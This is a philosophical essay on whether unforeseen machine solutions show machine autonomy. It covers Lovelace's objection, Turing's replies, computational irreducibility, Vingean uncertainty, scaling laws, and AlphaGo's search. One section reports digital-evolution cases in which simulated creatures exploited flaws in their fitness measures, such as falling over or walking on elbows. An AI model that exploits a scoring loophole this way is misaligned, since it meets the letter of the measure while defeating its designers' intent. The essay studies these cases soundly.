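# Unforeseen Innovations by Machines and the Minimal Notion of Machine Autonomy

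## Lovelace's claim and Turing's replies

Machines sometimes solve problems in ways their builders did not expect. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1940s about what such cases show. One view is that a program can only work out the consequences of what its makers put into it, so any apparent originality is theirs. Another is that the machine deserves some of the credit, and that an unexpected solution is a sign that it has at least a little autonomy from its makers.

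In a hypothetical case, a grower writes a program to heat her greenhouse cheaply. The program simulates the building, tries many thousands of timetables for the heaters, vents and water pumps, and keeps the one that burns the least fuel without letting the plants freeze. She expects it to shift the heating by an hour or so, but the winning timetable fills the irrigation tanks at noon, half a day before anyone needs the water. She suspects a bug until she checks the simulated temperatures hour by hour and sees that the full tanks absorb warmth all afternoon and release it at night, a method that also works in the real greenhouse. She had included the tanks in the simulation only because cold water chills the roots.

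The grower is the *designer*, the person or team that wrote the program or set up its training, with the knowledge and tools they had at the time. Filling the tanks at noon is an *innovation*, a solution that works, is new to the designers, and that they did not write into the system. "Write into" has a narrow sense here. The grower typed no instruction to fill the tanks at noon, but people disagree about whether she put the solution there in some wider sense.

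She failed at *anticipation*, which is working out a solution, or its kind, before the machine produces it. Her *surprise* was the failure of her own expectation, so it depended on her as well as on the machine. A neighbour who had kept barrels of water in his greenhouse for years might not have been surprised. Her hour with the temperatures was a *reconstruction*, which explains how the machine produced a solution after that solution has appeared. It is an open question whether any of this gives the program *minimal autonomy*, the least independence from its designers that would make a machine, and not only them, the source of a solution.

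### Note G and Hartree's use of it

The best-known denial comes from Ada Lovelace. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, planned but never completed a mechanical general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, then an obscure military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated the account into English and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. The translation and notes were published together in 1843.

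In Note G, Lovelace warns against exaggerated ideas of what the Engine could do. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and can do "whatever we *know how to order it* to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth. Its purpose is to make available what people already know.

It is easy to read too much into that last phrase. In Note F, just before, Lovelace points out that the Engine can work out a formula nobody has worked out before, provided we know the series of operations. Her example is the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 of the coefficients that describe its irregularities; fourteen of these differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. The Engine would eliminate the errors of calculation. She also imagines giving it arbitrary laws for series and getting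 numbers that no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considers this little more than "philosophical amusement".

Lovelace expected the Engine to print results that nobody knew, but she denied that it could originate the method for getting them. If her claim is that somebody has to know which operations to order, unexpected answers don't refute it. The grower knew the operations, which were to simulate, score and keep the best. Lovelace could say that the program did what its author knew how to order it to do, and that the author had not foreseen the result.

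A century later, the physicist and computing pioneer Douglas Hartree used Lovelace's remark to argue against talk of thinking machines. In November 1946 he had written to the *Times* to object to the term "electronic brain", because the new computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators. He added Lovelace's words to his case in a book of June 1949, and according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he seems to have been the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work. His quarrel with Alan Turing, the mathematician who had set out the theory of computing machines in 1936, was partly about what computers were for. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree stressed their speed of calculation and had in mind physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was thinking of biology and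 cognition, and of machines that might outperform people intellectually.

### What Turing said in 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the objection its usual name, "Lady Lovelace's Objection". The same paper proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing begins by agreeing with Hartree, whose 1949 book was milder than the letter. In the book, Hartree allowed that one might some day build equipment that would "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He said only that the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have this property.

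Turing takes this as a point about Lovelace's evidence, then argues that the Analytical Engine may, in a sense, have had the property all along. Suppose that some machine that works in discrete steps has the property. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked that machine. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the supposition. It shows that Lovelace could not have settled the matter by looking at the Engine, but it gives no reason to think that any machine originates anything.

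Turing answers the complaint that a machine can never do anything "really new" by pointing out that people can't be sure their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. He offers this only to deflect the complaint. If the reply succeeds, it lowers the standard of originality set by humans but leaves open whether machines meet it.

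Turing thinks a better variant of the objection is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". His often-quoted reply, drawn from experience, is that machines surprise him "with great frequency". He explains that this happens because he calculates in a hurry. For example, he assumes that the voltage at two points is the same, forgets that he assumed it, and is surprised by the result.

Turing's reply that machines often surprise him refutes the claim that they can never do so. But it is very weak evidence that machines are original, since by Turing's own account the surprise comes from his slipshod arithmetic, and a more careful engineer would not have felt it. It also answers a claim that Lovelace did not make. Sylvie Delacroix, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), calls this substitution peculiar. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise was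 due to some creative mental act on Turing's part and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised takes such an act whether the cause is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". That is true, but it hardly helps him, because if a book can surprise its reader without having originated anything, surprise cannot be what distinguishes an originator.

Turing's next point is better. He suggests that people think machines cannot surprise them because they assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Nobody believes this when it is stated plainly, but the step from "she wrote every line" to "she knew everything that would come of it" depends on it. The grower typed in the equations by which water takes up heat, and the behaviour of the tanks followed from them, but she did not see that it followed. Turing adds that people who make this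 mistake go on to suppose that there is no virtue in merely working out consequences. His remark removes one bad reason for refusing the machine credit, but working out consequences is not itself a good reason to give it credit, because a pocket calculator does that too.

Turing's replies are consistent with machines being predictable. In the same paper he says that anyone who has the complete table of a discrete machine's states can predict what it will do, and that this is closer to being practical than the prediction Laplace imagined for the whole universe. The table would be long, since Turing puts the number of possible states of the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000. He also mentions a small program of his on that computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Turing, who had the program, defies anyone who sees only its replies to learn enough from them to predict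 the answer to a number not yet tried.

### Learning machines

Near the end of the paper, Turing returns to Lovelace's claim with a different reply. He proposes writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher might use rewards and punishments, with the machine built so that a punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward makes them more likely. The experimenter tries one child machine, sees how well it learns, and then tries another, a process Turing compares to evolution. He had taught one such machine a few things, but says his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

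Turing writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasts this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He says the view that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do looks strange when the machine can learn.

An obvious objection is that a machine's rules cannot change, since a full statement of them already covers how it will react to any history. Turing grants this, but says that learning changes more modest rules that hold only for a time. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because its text provides for its own amendment. A defender of Lovelace can therefore still say that the designers ordered the fixed rules. She can less easily say that they knew how to order the particular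 skill, because the machine can acquire it without anyone knowing how the skill works.

This reply goes deeper than the one about surprise because it addresses the method, which was the subject of Lovelace's claim. Turing also lists three things that shape an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and experience other than education. A designer supplies the initial state and a teacher supplies the education, but the other experience need not come from either. If a machine learns something from experience that nobody arranged, what it learns may have a source other than its makers, although that source might be the surroundings rather than the machine.

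### The broadcast of 1951 and Abramson's condition

In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing went further than he had in print. He said that if people gave a machine a program that resulted in its "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something", rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality therefore entirely human. Darren Abramson quotes the passage in *Descartes' influence on Turing* (2011).

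In 1950 Turing had used surprise only to refute the claim that machines never surprise anyone. Here he treats our failure to anticipate a result as a reason to give the machine credit. The word "interesting" excludes surprises that come from misjudged voltages, and "entirely" allows the designers a share of the credit. Both descriptions fit the grower's case, since the solution was implicit in her program and she had not anticipated it. Turing says which description he is inclined toward but gives no argument for it.

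In another text from 1951, Turing says it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure developed into a form somebody had intended beforehand. He calls this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. So learning alone does not earn the machine any credit if the teacher already had the end product in mind.

Abramson, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, finds a single thesis behind these remarks, which he calls the *epistemic-limitation condition*. It holds that a computer can think only if its behaviour is "unpredictable, even by someone who has access to its programming". In an earlier article, *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008), he argued that learning machines matter to Turing as an answer to Lovelace. Other readers had supposed that they answered the objection from mathematical logic that any given machine must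 fail on some questions. On Abramson's reading, Turing's main reply to Lovelace is the one about learning, not the remark about hasty calculation.

The clause about access matters most because it rules out surprise that comes only from not knowing the program. Abramson imagines a programmer and former composer who devises an algorithm that produces the symphonies of her earlier career. She tells nobody how it works and dies as the computer starts up. Every listener is surprised, but no one who knew the story would say that the computer had originated the symphonies. By this standard, Turing's sixteen-figure puzzle proves little, since it baffles only people who have not seen the program.

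According to Abramson, a machine can meet the condition by learning, but some learning machines will fail it. The only certainty is that a machine will fail if it contains nothing except programs its builders already understood.

Abramson presents the condition as necessary for thinking, on Turing's view, and says nothing about autonomy, so using it as a mark of autonomy requires a separate argument. He also describes it in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place it concerns prediction, and in another it concerns the lack of understanding that remains even after one has seen how the machine works. Turing says that the ignorant teacher may still be able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour, which is prediction without understanding. The grower had not predicted the outcome but understood it once she had looked at her temperatures. Abramson's discussion of debugging fits the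 second description better, since a programmer can always print out the complete state of the computer but often cannot tell from it what the program is doing.

The condition also needs a limit on the resources available to the person with the program, since with unlimited time she could work through any finished run by hand. A natural limit is the resources the creator had. The Lovelace Test of 2001 sets the same limit, according to *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), but it concerns explaining an output rather than predicting it. With this limit, the epistemic-limitation condition requires a machine to perform in ways unforeseen by its creator or by anyone with the creator's resources. Abramson prefers "creator" to "designer" because calling a thing designed suggests that somebody conceived its behaviour beforehand, though "designer" as defined above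 does not suggest this.

### The argument in steps

Turing never wrote out the route from an unexpected solution to an autonomous machine. His broadcast covers most of it, and the last step goes beyond anything he claimed there:

1. The designers did not anticipate the solution.
2. So they did not put it there.
3. So the machine is its source.
4. So the machine has minimal autonomy.

Step 1 could mean either that the designers happened not to foresee the solution or that they could not have foreseen it. The grower's case is the first kind, because she could easily have thought of the tanks herself. The next section covers when foresight is impossible even for someone who has the program, and the section after it covers recorded cases in which a machine surprised its builders.

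The inference to step 2 depends on what "put it there" means. If designers put in whatever follows from their rules, the inference fails, because the grower put the noon filling there without knowing it. It holds almost by definition if they put in only what they had in mind. Reconstruction matters here because an explanation that traces a solution back to the designers' own choices seems to make the solution theirs after all. Two sections discuss this, one on the Lovelace Test and one on how far people can in practice explain what their machines have done.

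Even if the designers did not supply the solution, step 3 does not immediately follow, because the solution might have come from chance or from the people whose work the machine learned from. The section on objections covers these alternatives, along with the complaint that surprise is only a fact about the observer.

Step 4 needs an account of autonomy modest enough for a machine to satisfy but strict enough to exclude a thermostat. A later section compares the candidates. No solution could persuade a sceptic who holds that every artefact depends by its nature on the people who made it, regardless of what they foresaw. *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* (2013) interprets Lovelace as such a sceptic. The section on whether anything designed can be autonomous deals with that position separately.

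## Why designers cannot foresee every solution

The grower could have thought of the water tanks herself, so her case shows only that she did not foresee the solution. Some programs seem to produce results that their designers could not have foreseen even with the whole program in front of them. This is puzzling when the program is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing given the same input. Turing said that a complete table of such a machine's states would let anyone predict what it will do.

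### A program that fits in two sentences

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, came across a very small example in the early 1980s while going through the 256 simplest programs of one type, the elementary cellular automata. Each starts with a row of black and white cells and repeatedly computes a new row below the last. A new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours.

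The program that caught Wolfram's attention is called Rule 30. If the cell above or its right neighbour is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour. If both are white, the new cell copies the left neighbour.

The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. The cell directly below the black one has black above it and white to its upper left, so it is black. The cell to its left has black to its upper right and white to its upper left, so it is also black. The cell to its right has white above it and to its upper right, so it copies the cell to its upper left, which is the original black cell. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the second row is therefore 111. In the third row, the middle cell has black above it and to its upper left, so it is white.

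| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |

Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 in only one of the eight possible cases, putting a black cell instead of a white one below three black cells. But Rule 158 has a simple pattern, which Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) write out in full in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Every even-numbered row is the block 1110 repeated, with a 1 at the end, so anyone can write down row 1,000 as 500 copies of 1110 and a final 1 without working out the earlier rows. Nobody has found such a formula for Rule 30, so finding row 1,000 takes about a million applications of the rule. Someone who knows the program and its input perfectly may still have no idea what that row contains.

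Pinball, unlike Rule 30, is unpredictable because the player can't know exactly where the ball started. AI Impacts, a research group, explains in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Rule 30's starting row is known exactly, so predicting a later row only requires doing the computation.

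### The work of getting to the answer

Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run it through all n steps. In 1985 he conjectured that most systems are like this. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the definition is too strict if taken literally, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. Such a program would avoid the system's actual intermediate states without being a real shortcut.

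They therefore propose a looser definition. A system is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for any n, must produce data along the way from which a second program could recover each earlier state with very little extra work. They prove that, for such a system, no program can be faster than an efficient simulation by more than a constant factor.

They leave open whether any particular system fits the definition. Their candidates include Rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below the original black one. One question is whether anybody can find the nth cell of that column in fewer than about n steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a website about unsolved problems.

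Nobody has found a shortcut in forty years, which is some evidence that none exists, but mathematicians have wrongly ruled out shortcuts before. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s they assumed nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier digits. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip the earlier digits, although his method still takes at least about n steps.

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, firmly supports part of this idea. It implies that no predictor can take the text of any program and an input and work out whether the program will answer yes within a certain time limit, while using much less time than the limit. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that feeds its own text to the predictor and then gives the opposite of the predicted answer. Because the predictor is fast, this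 program would finish within the limit, and the prediction about it would be wrong.

In its exact form, the theorem describes how running time grows with the input size n. For example, a computer can solve certain problems in about n² log² n steps, but no program can solve them in about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye derive from the theorem that nobody can speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by much more than a factor of log² n.

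The theorem therefore rules out a general shortcut for finding out what programs will do, but it doesn't show that Rule 30 or the grower's program is one of the hard cases. It also covers only methods that have to work for inputs of every size. A fast program always exists for a single finite answer, because it can just print that answer, but somebody has to know the answer to write the program.

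In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau built a definition of emergence on the same idea. He considers a system made of many small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and looking at the result.

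His main example is the Game of Life, a grid-based cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict. A block of four living cells never changes, because each cell has three living neighbours. But a pattern of five cells called the R pentomino grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. Its growth eventually stops, a weakly emergent property that people discovered by running the pattern. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

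Bedau insists that the need to simulate is a fact about the system, not about human limitations. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate, though much faster. Critics such as Wilson (2013), whose objection appears in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, reply that a definition in terms of what one can derive is really about knowledge. Bedau's position seems coherent, since whether a short derivation exists doesn't depend on whether anybody has found it. But his evidence about the R pentomino, that "as far as anyone knows" one can only let it run, describes only what people have managed so far.

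Weak emergence doesn't prevent prediction either. Bedau points out that anyone who has the rule and all the outside conditions can predict the system with complete certainty by simulating it. If the grower had first run her program on a neighbour's computer, she would have known the solution before her own machine produced it, but only because the neighbour's machine had already produced it.

Designers sometimes depend on a machine because they cannot get the result with much less work than the machine does. This dependence is poor evidence of the machine's originality, since Lovelace would have depended on the Analytical Engine in the same way to calculate the moon's coefficients.

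### No method works for every program

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case. The proof again uses a contrary program, this time without a time limit. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

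*Rice's theorem* of 1953 extends this result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. As Yampolskiy (2019) summarises it in *Unpredictability of AI*, no effective method can decide whether a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers what a program computes, not features of its text such as length, which anyone can check.

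Every method for deciding whether programs stop gives a wrong answer or no answer for some programs. It doesn't follow that there is one program on which every method fails. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is easy to judge. Even for a very obscure program, either "it stops" or "it never stops" is correct, and a person might find a proof of the right answer that works only for that program.

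In the Game of Life, a question that no general method can answer can still be answered for particular patterns. Conway proved that one can build a universal computer out of Life patterns, and Bedau notes that, because of this, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a little thought shows that the block never changes, and simulating the R pentomino for 1,103 steps shows that it settles down.

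Zwirn and Delahaye mention a result that comes closer to individual programs. For every formal system of axioms, there is a machine that never stops, although nobody can prove this within the system. So a mathematician who only ever used one set of axioms could not settle whether some particular programs stop. She could still do so by adopting stronger axioms, if she had reason to believe them.

Undecidability explains very few of the surprises that designers get. The grower's program tries a fixed number of timetables and stops, so she can find out what it will print by running it. Some properties can be proved without running the program at all. For example, one can prove that a program which doubles whole numbers will never print an odd one. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, therefore overstate the results of Turing and Alonzo Church when they say these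 showed that nobody can guarantee an algorithm's properties "without actually running said algorithm". Running a program doesn't always help either, since somebody who has watched it for a year without seeing it stop still doesn't know whether it will.

### What the designers leave to the data

People have the whole program for Rule 30 and the Game of Life. The designers of a learning machine, however, write a training procedure, and the data then determine much of what the finished machine does.

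Suppose the grower has a second program that decides how far to open the vents. It multiplies the outdoor temperature, the sunshine and the wind speed each by its own number, called a *parameter*, and adds up the results. Every evening it compares the day's indoor temperature with the one she wanted, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. If she installed the same code on a windy coast and in a sheltered valley, the parameters would differ after one summer, and the two programs would open the vents differently in the same weather. Neural networks, including the ones behind today's language models, learn in broadly this way, though the largest have many billions of parameters.

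Someone who has read only the training code therefore can't predict what the machine will do, because the code alone doesn't determine it. If she also has the data and a record of any random choices made in training, she could in principle repeat the training, and the obstacle is again the amount of computation. She might still not understand the resulting parameters, but that is a problem for reconstructing how the machine reached a solution rather than for anticipating the solution.

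A machine that keeps learning in use is unpredictable for a different reason. The vent program will depend on next summer's weather, which nobody can know yet. Of the sources of unpredictability discussed so far, this is the only one that more computing would not remove, and the one most clearly outside the machine.

In simulated evolution, agents can change the conditions they evolve under. Bedau describes Norman Packard's model of simple agents that move around a grid looking for resources. Each agent inherits genes that determine how it reacts to what it senses, and these genes mutate when agents reproduce. The agents use up resources and bump into one another, so each generation changes the conditions the next must survive in. The only known way to find out which strategies will evolve is to run the model.

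The experimenters could still predict some of the population's behaviour. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, they had found that populations did best near the point where the gene pool changes from frozen to disordered, at rates of roughly one in a thousand to one in a hundred. When they let the mutation rate itself evolve, they expected it to move towards that range, and it did. They had also reasoned that a population with nothing worth preserving would do better with more mutation. When they scrambled the genes of every living agent mid-run, making everything the population had learned worthless, mutation rates rose sharply, then fell as the agents became good at finding resources again.

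### Predicting a stronger player

Designers also cannot fully foresee a machine's choices when those choices are better than their own. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge planned a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than his own runs into this problem.

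Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's story and turns it into an argument about chess. In the 1990s IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If one of its programmers could have predicted its move in any position, he could have played as well as Deep Blue by making that move himself. But none of the programmers could play that well, so none of them could predict all its moves. Yampolskiy applies the same reasoning to a machine more intelligent than any person and presents it as a proof that nobody could consistently predict its decisions.

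The argument is sound within limits. It rules out predicting *every* move, but a weak player can often predict a single one, such as an obvious recapture. It doesn't apply to very simple games like noughts and crosses, because people already know the best play. It also assumes, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* specifies, that people predict "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment there that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. That is true, but such a person would also play as well as Deep Blue, if her opponent could wait long enough. The argument shows that a person cannot match a stronger player's choices by her own thinking in the time available.

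The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a machine can be unpredictable without being more capable than its designer. According to another Arbital entry that Yampolskiy quotes, a system that is less competent overall might still search a range of possibilities that people find hard to handle. The grower's program contains only a few equations about greenhouses, but it found the noon filling because it tried timetables she would have dismissed as silly.

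*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, describes how people can predict a superior player's success without predicting each move. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too poor a player to tell their moves apart. He would guess whichever move looked best to him, so his guess in any given position would be the same for both men. But he still expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will arrive.

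This confidence depends on knowing what the other party is aiming at and believing that they are good at getting it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. A person playing Deep Blue writes down, before each of its moves, how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it has probably found something she missed and expects to lose sooner, whereas she would take the same move from RandomBlue as a probable blunder.

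### What designers can still foresee

Yudkowsky could foresee that Kasparov would succeed without foreseeing how. The "how" includes both the exact solution and its kind. The grower ran her program expecting it to save fuel, but she didn't foresee the exact timetable or the kind of solution, which was to store heat in water. In Packard's model, by contrast, the experimenters foresaw the kind of mutation rate that would evolve but not the strategies that evolved with it.

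Even an irreducible system's general behaviour can be predictable. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells in elementary cellular automata with single larger cells, which discards the fine detail. In many cases they found a new automaton that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the old one. At least one of the automata they simplified this way is irreducible and can act as a universal computer. Statistics can also help predict general behaviour. A *glider* is a five-cell pattern that moves across the Life grid, and in general one cannot tell whether a random pattern will soon produce one without running it. Bedau ran many random patterns and found that most of them do.

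The developers of language models are in a similar position. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied a language model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of unseen text. They found that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power C for training, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a law of this type to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

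Developers can use a forecast of the loss to predict a model's average success, but not which particular things it will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including three-digit addition, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* they defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve from the small models. Unlike Bedau's definition, theirs doesn't involve simulation.

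Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. Steady improvement on individual digits would therefore look like a sudden new ability to researchers who scored only whole answers.

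This explanation removes much of the mystery, but people who use a model for arithmetic still need the whole answer to be right. And developers can draw the smooth curve only for tasks they have already thought to test on small models. Forecasts for particular tasks have also been unreliable. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Developers can therefore forecast a model's average success at predicting text much better than they can forecast which tasks it will master.

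### Three grades of unforeseeability

Step 1 of the argument in the previous section was that the designers did not anticipate the solution. This claim can take three forms, from weakest to strongest: nobody foresaw the solution, these designers could not have foreseen it, or no one could have.

It is easy to show that nobody foresaw a solution, but this proves little. The designers may have been in a hurry, as Turing was when he made assumptions about voltages, or they may never have thought about the matter. The grower might have foreseen the solution after an afternoon with a book on greenhouses.

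If people know a deterministic program's input, it is almost never true that no one could have foreseen its solution. Irreducibility would mean that prediction requires a lot of computation, but not that it is impossible, and undecidability rules out only a method that works for all programs. When a solution really could not have been foreseen, the cause is usually something outside the program, such as next summer's weather or the thirteenth bounce of a pinball. It would be odd to credit a machine with a solution because people could not predict these outside factors.

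An intermediate claim is that the designers could not have foreseen the solution with the knowledge, tools and time they had. This is the claim that matters for the epistemic-limitation condition. The amount of computation required, the effects of training data and a machine's superior skill can each make it true. Its truth also depends on who the designers are, because a solution that one team could not have foreseen may be obvious to another that has better computers or has seen a similar case.

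It is difficult to show that the designers of a real machine could not have foreseen its solution, because failing to foresee something is not the same as being unable to. The evidence is stronger if the designers seriously tried to find the best solution themselves, or if experts who had worked on the problem for years also missed it. It also matters whether they needed to foresee the exact solution or only the kind of solution. The grower could never have worked out the exact timetable in her head, but the same is true of a large company's payroll, and nobody thinks payroll software is original. She could have foreseen that the solution would store heat in the tanks. The argument that designers did not put a solution into their machine is much stronger if they could not have foreseen even the kind of solution it would find.

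## Cases in which a machine's solution surprised its builders

The grower and her water tanks are invented, but researchers have recorded many real cases like hers. In the most useful ones, people stated what they had asked the machine for and what they expected, so readers can see exactly where the expectation failed.

### Falling creatures, elbows and a step counter

Many of the older cases come from digital evolution, a method that imitates natural selection in software. A program starts with a population of random designs and scores each one with a formula called the *fitness function*. It copies the best designs with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of results that surprised researchers in the field, selected from 90 submissions. Because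 the stories were selected, they can't show how often such surprises happen, but they come from the people who ran the experiments.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped they would evolve clever limbs or snake-like motion to travel over land. His fitness function was a creature's average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which turned their potential energy into speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving a little longer. Anyone watching the simulation could see the trick, and Sims stopped it by giving each creature time to collapse before the program began measuring its speed.

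Peter Krcah built on this work with creatures that were supposed to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some turned into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Both loopholes depended on being tall, but closing the first had not helped Krcah foresee the second.

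Unlike Sims and Krcah, who had written down a goal that differed from the one they had in mind, Antoine Cully and his colleagues got exactly what they had asked for, but it still surprised them. They wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury, so they used a simulator to build a large stock of gaits in advance. Their program sorted gaits by the fraction of the time that each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions. The team assumed that the program could never find a gait for the combination in which all six fractions were zero, but it did. In the video, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact before the flip did not count.

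Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients, gaining points for covering more of it and losing points for stepping off. An organism could sense whether there was a nutrient underneath it and whether the trail turned left or right, but it could not sense that the trail had ended. The designers concluded that even the best organism would take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism got a perfect score. When they analysed it, they found that it counted its steps and stopped after a fixed number, exactly at the end of the trail, which they had not considered possible.

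Most readers will feel that they would have thought of the falling creatures. Lehman and colleagues warn that this is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was after learning that it happened. Their warning is a good reason to believe that the experimenters were surprised, but not that they could not have foreseen the result. Sims might have found the problem with his formula by spending an afternoon with a physics student. The elbow-walking robot is better evidence that a result could not have been foreseen, because its designers had considered that case and judged it impossible. In all four cases, the experimenters understood the solution soon after they looked at it closely. A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved, discussed in a later section on reconstruction, was much harder to explain.

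### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee had predicted that he would lose at most one game, but he lost four.

David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues had described an earlier version in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from games people had played on an internet server, until it could guess the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. They also trained a *value network* on games the program had played against itself, to estimate who was winning.

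AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating many continuations. At each position in a simulation, it scored every move by adding the average result of the simulations that had already tried it to a bonus, then took the move with the highest score. The bonus was proportional to P√N/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that tried the move. At the end, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. A move that people would hardly ever play starts with a tiny bonus, but the bonus grows while the move remains untried. Once the search tries it, good results can make up for the low P.

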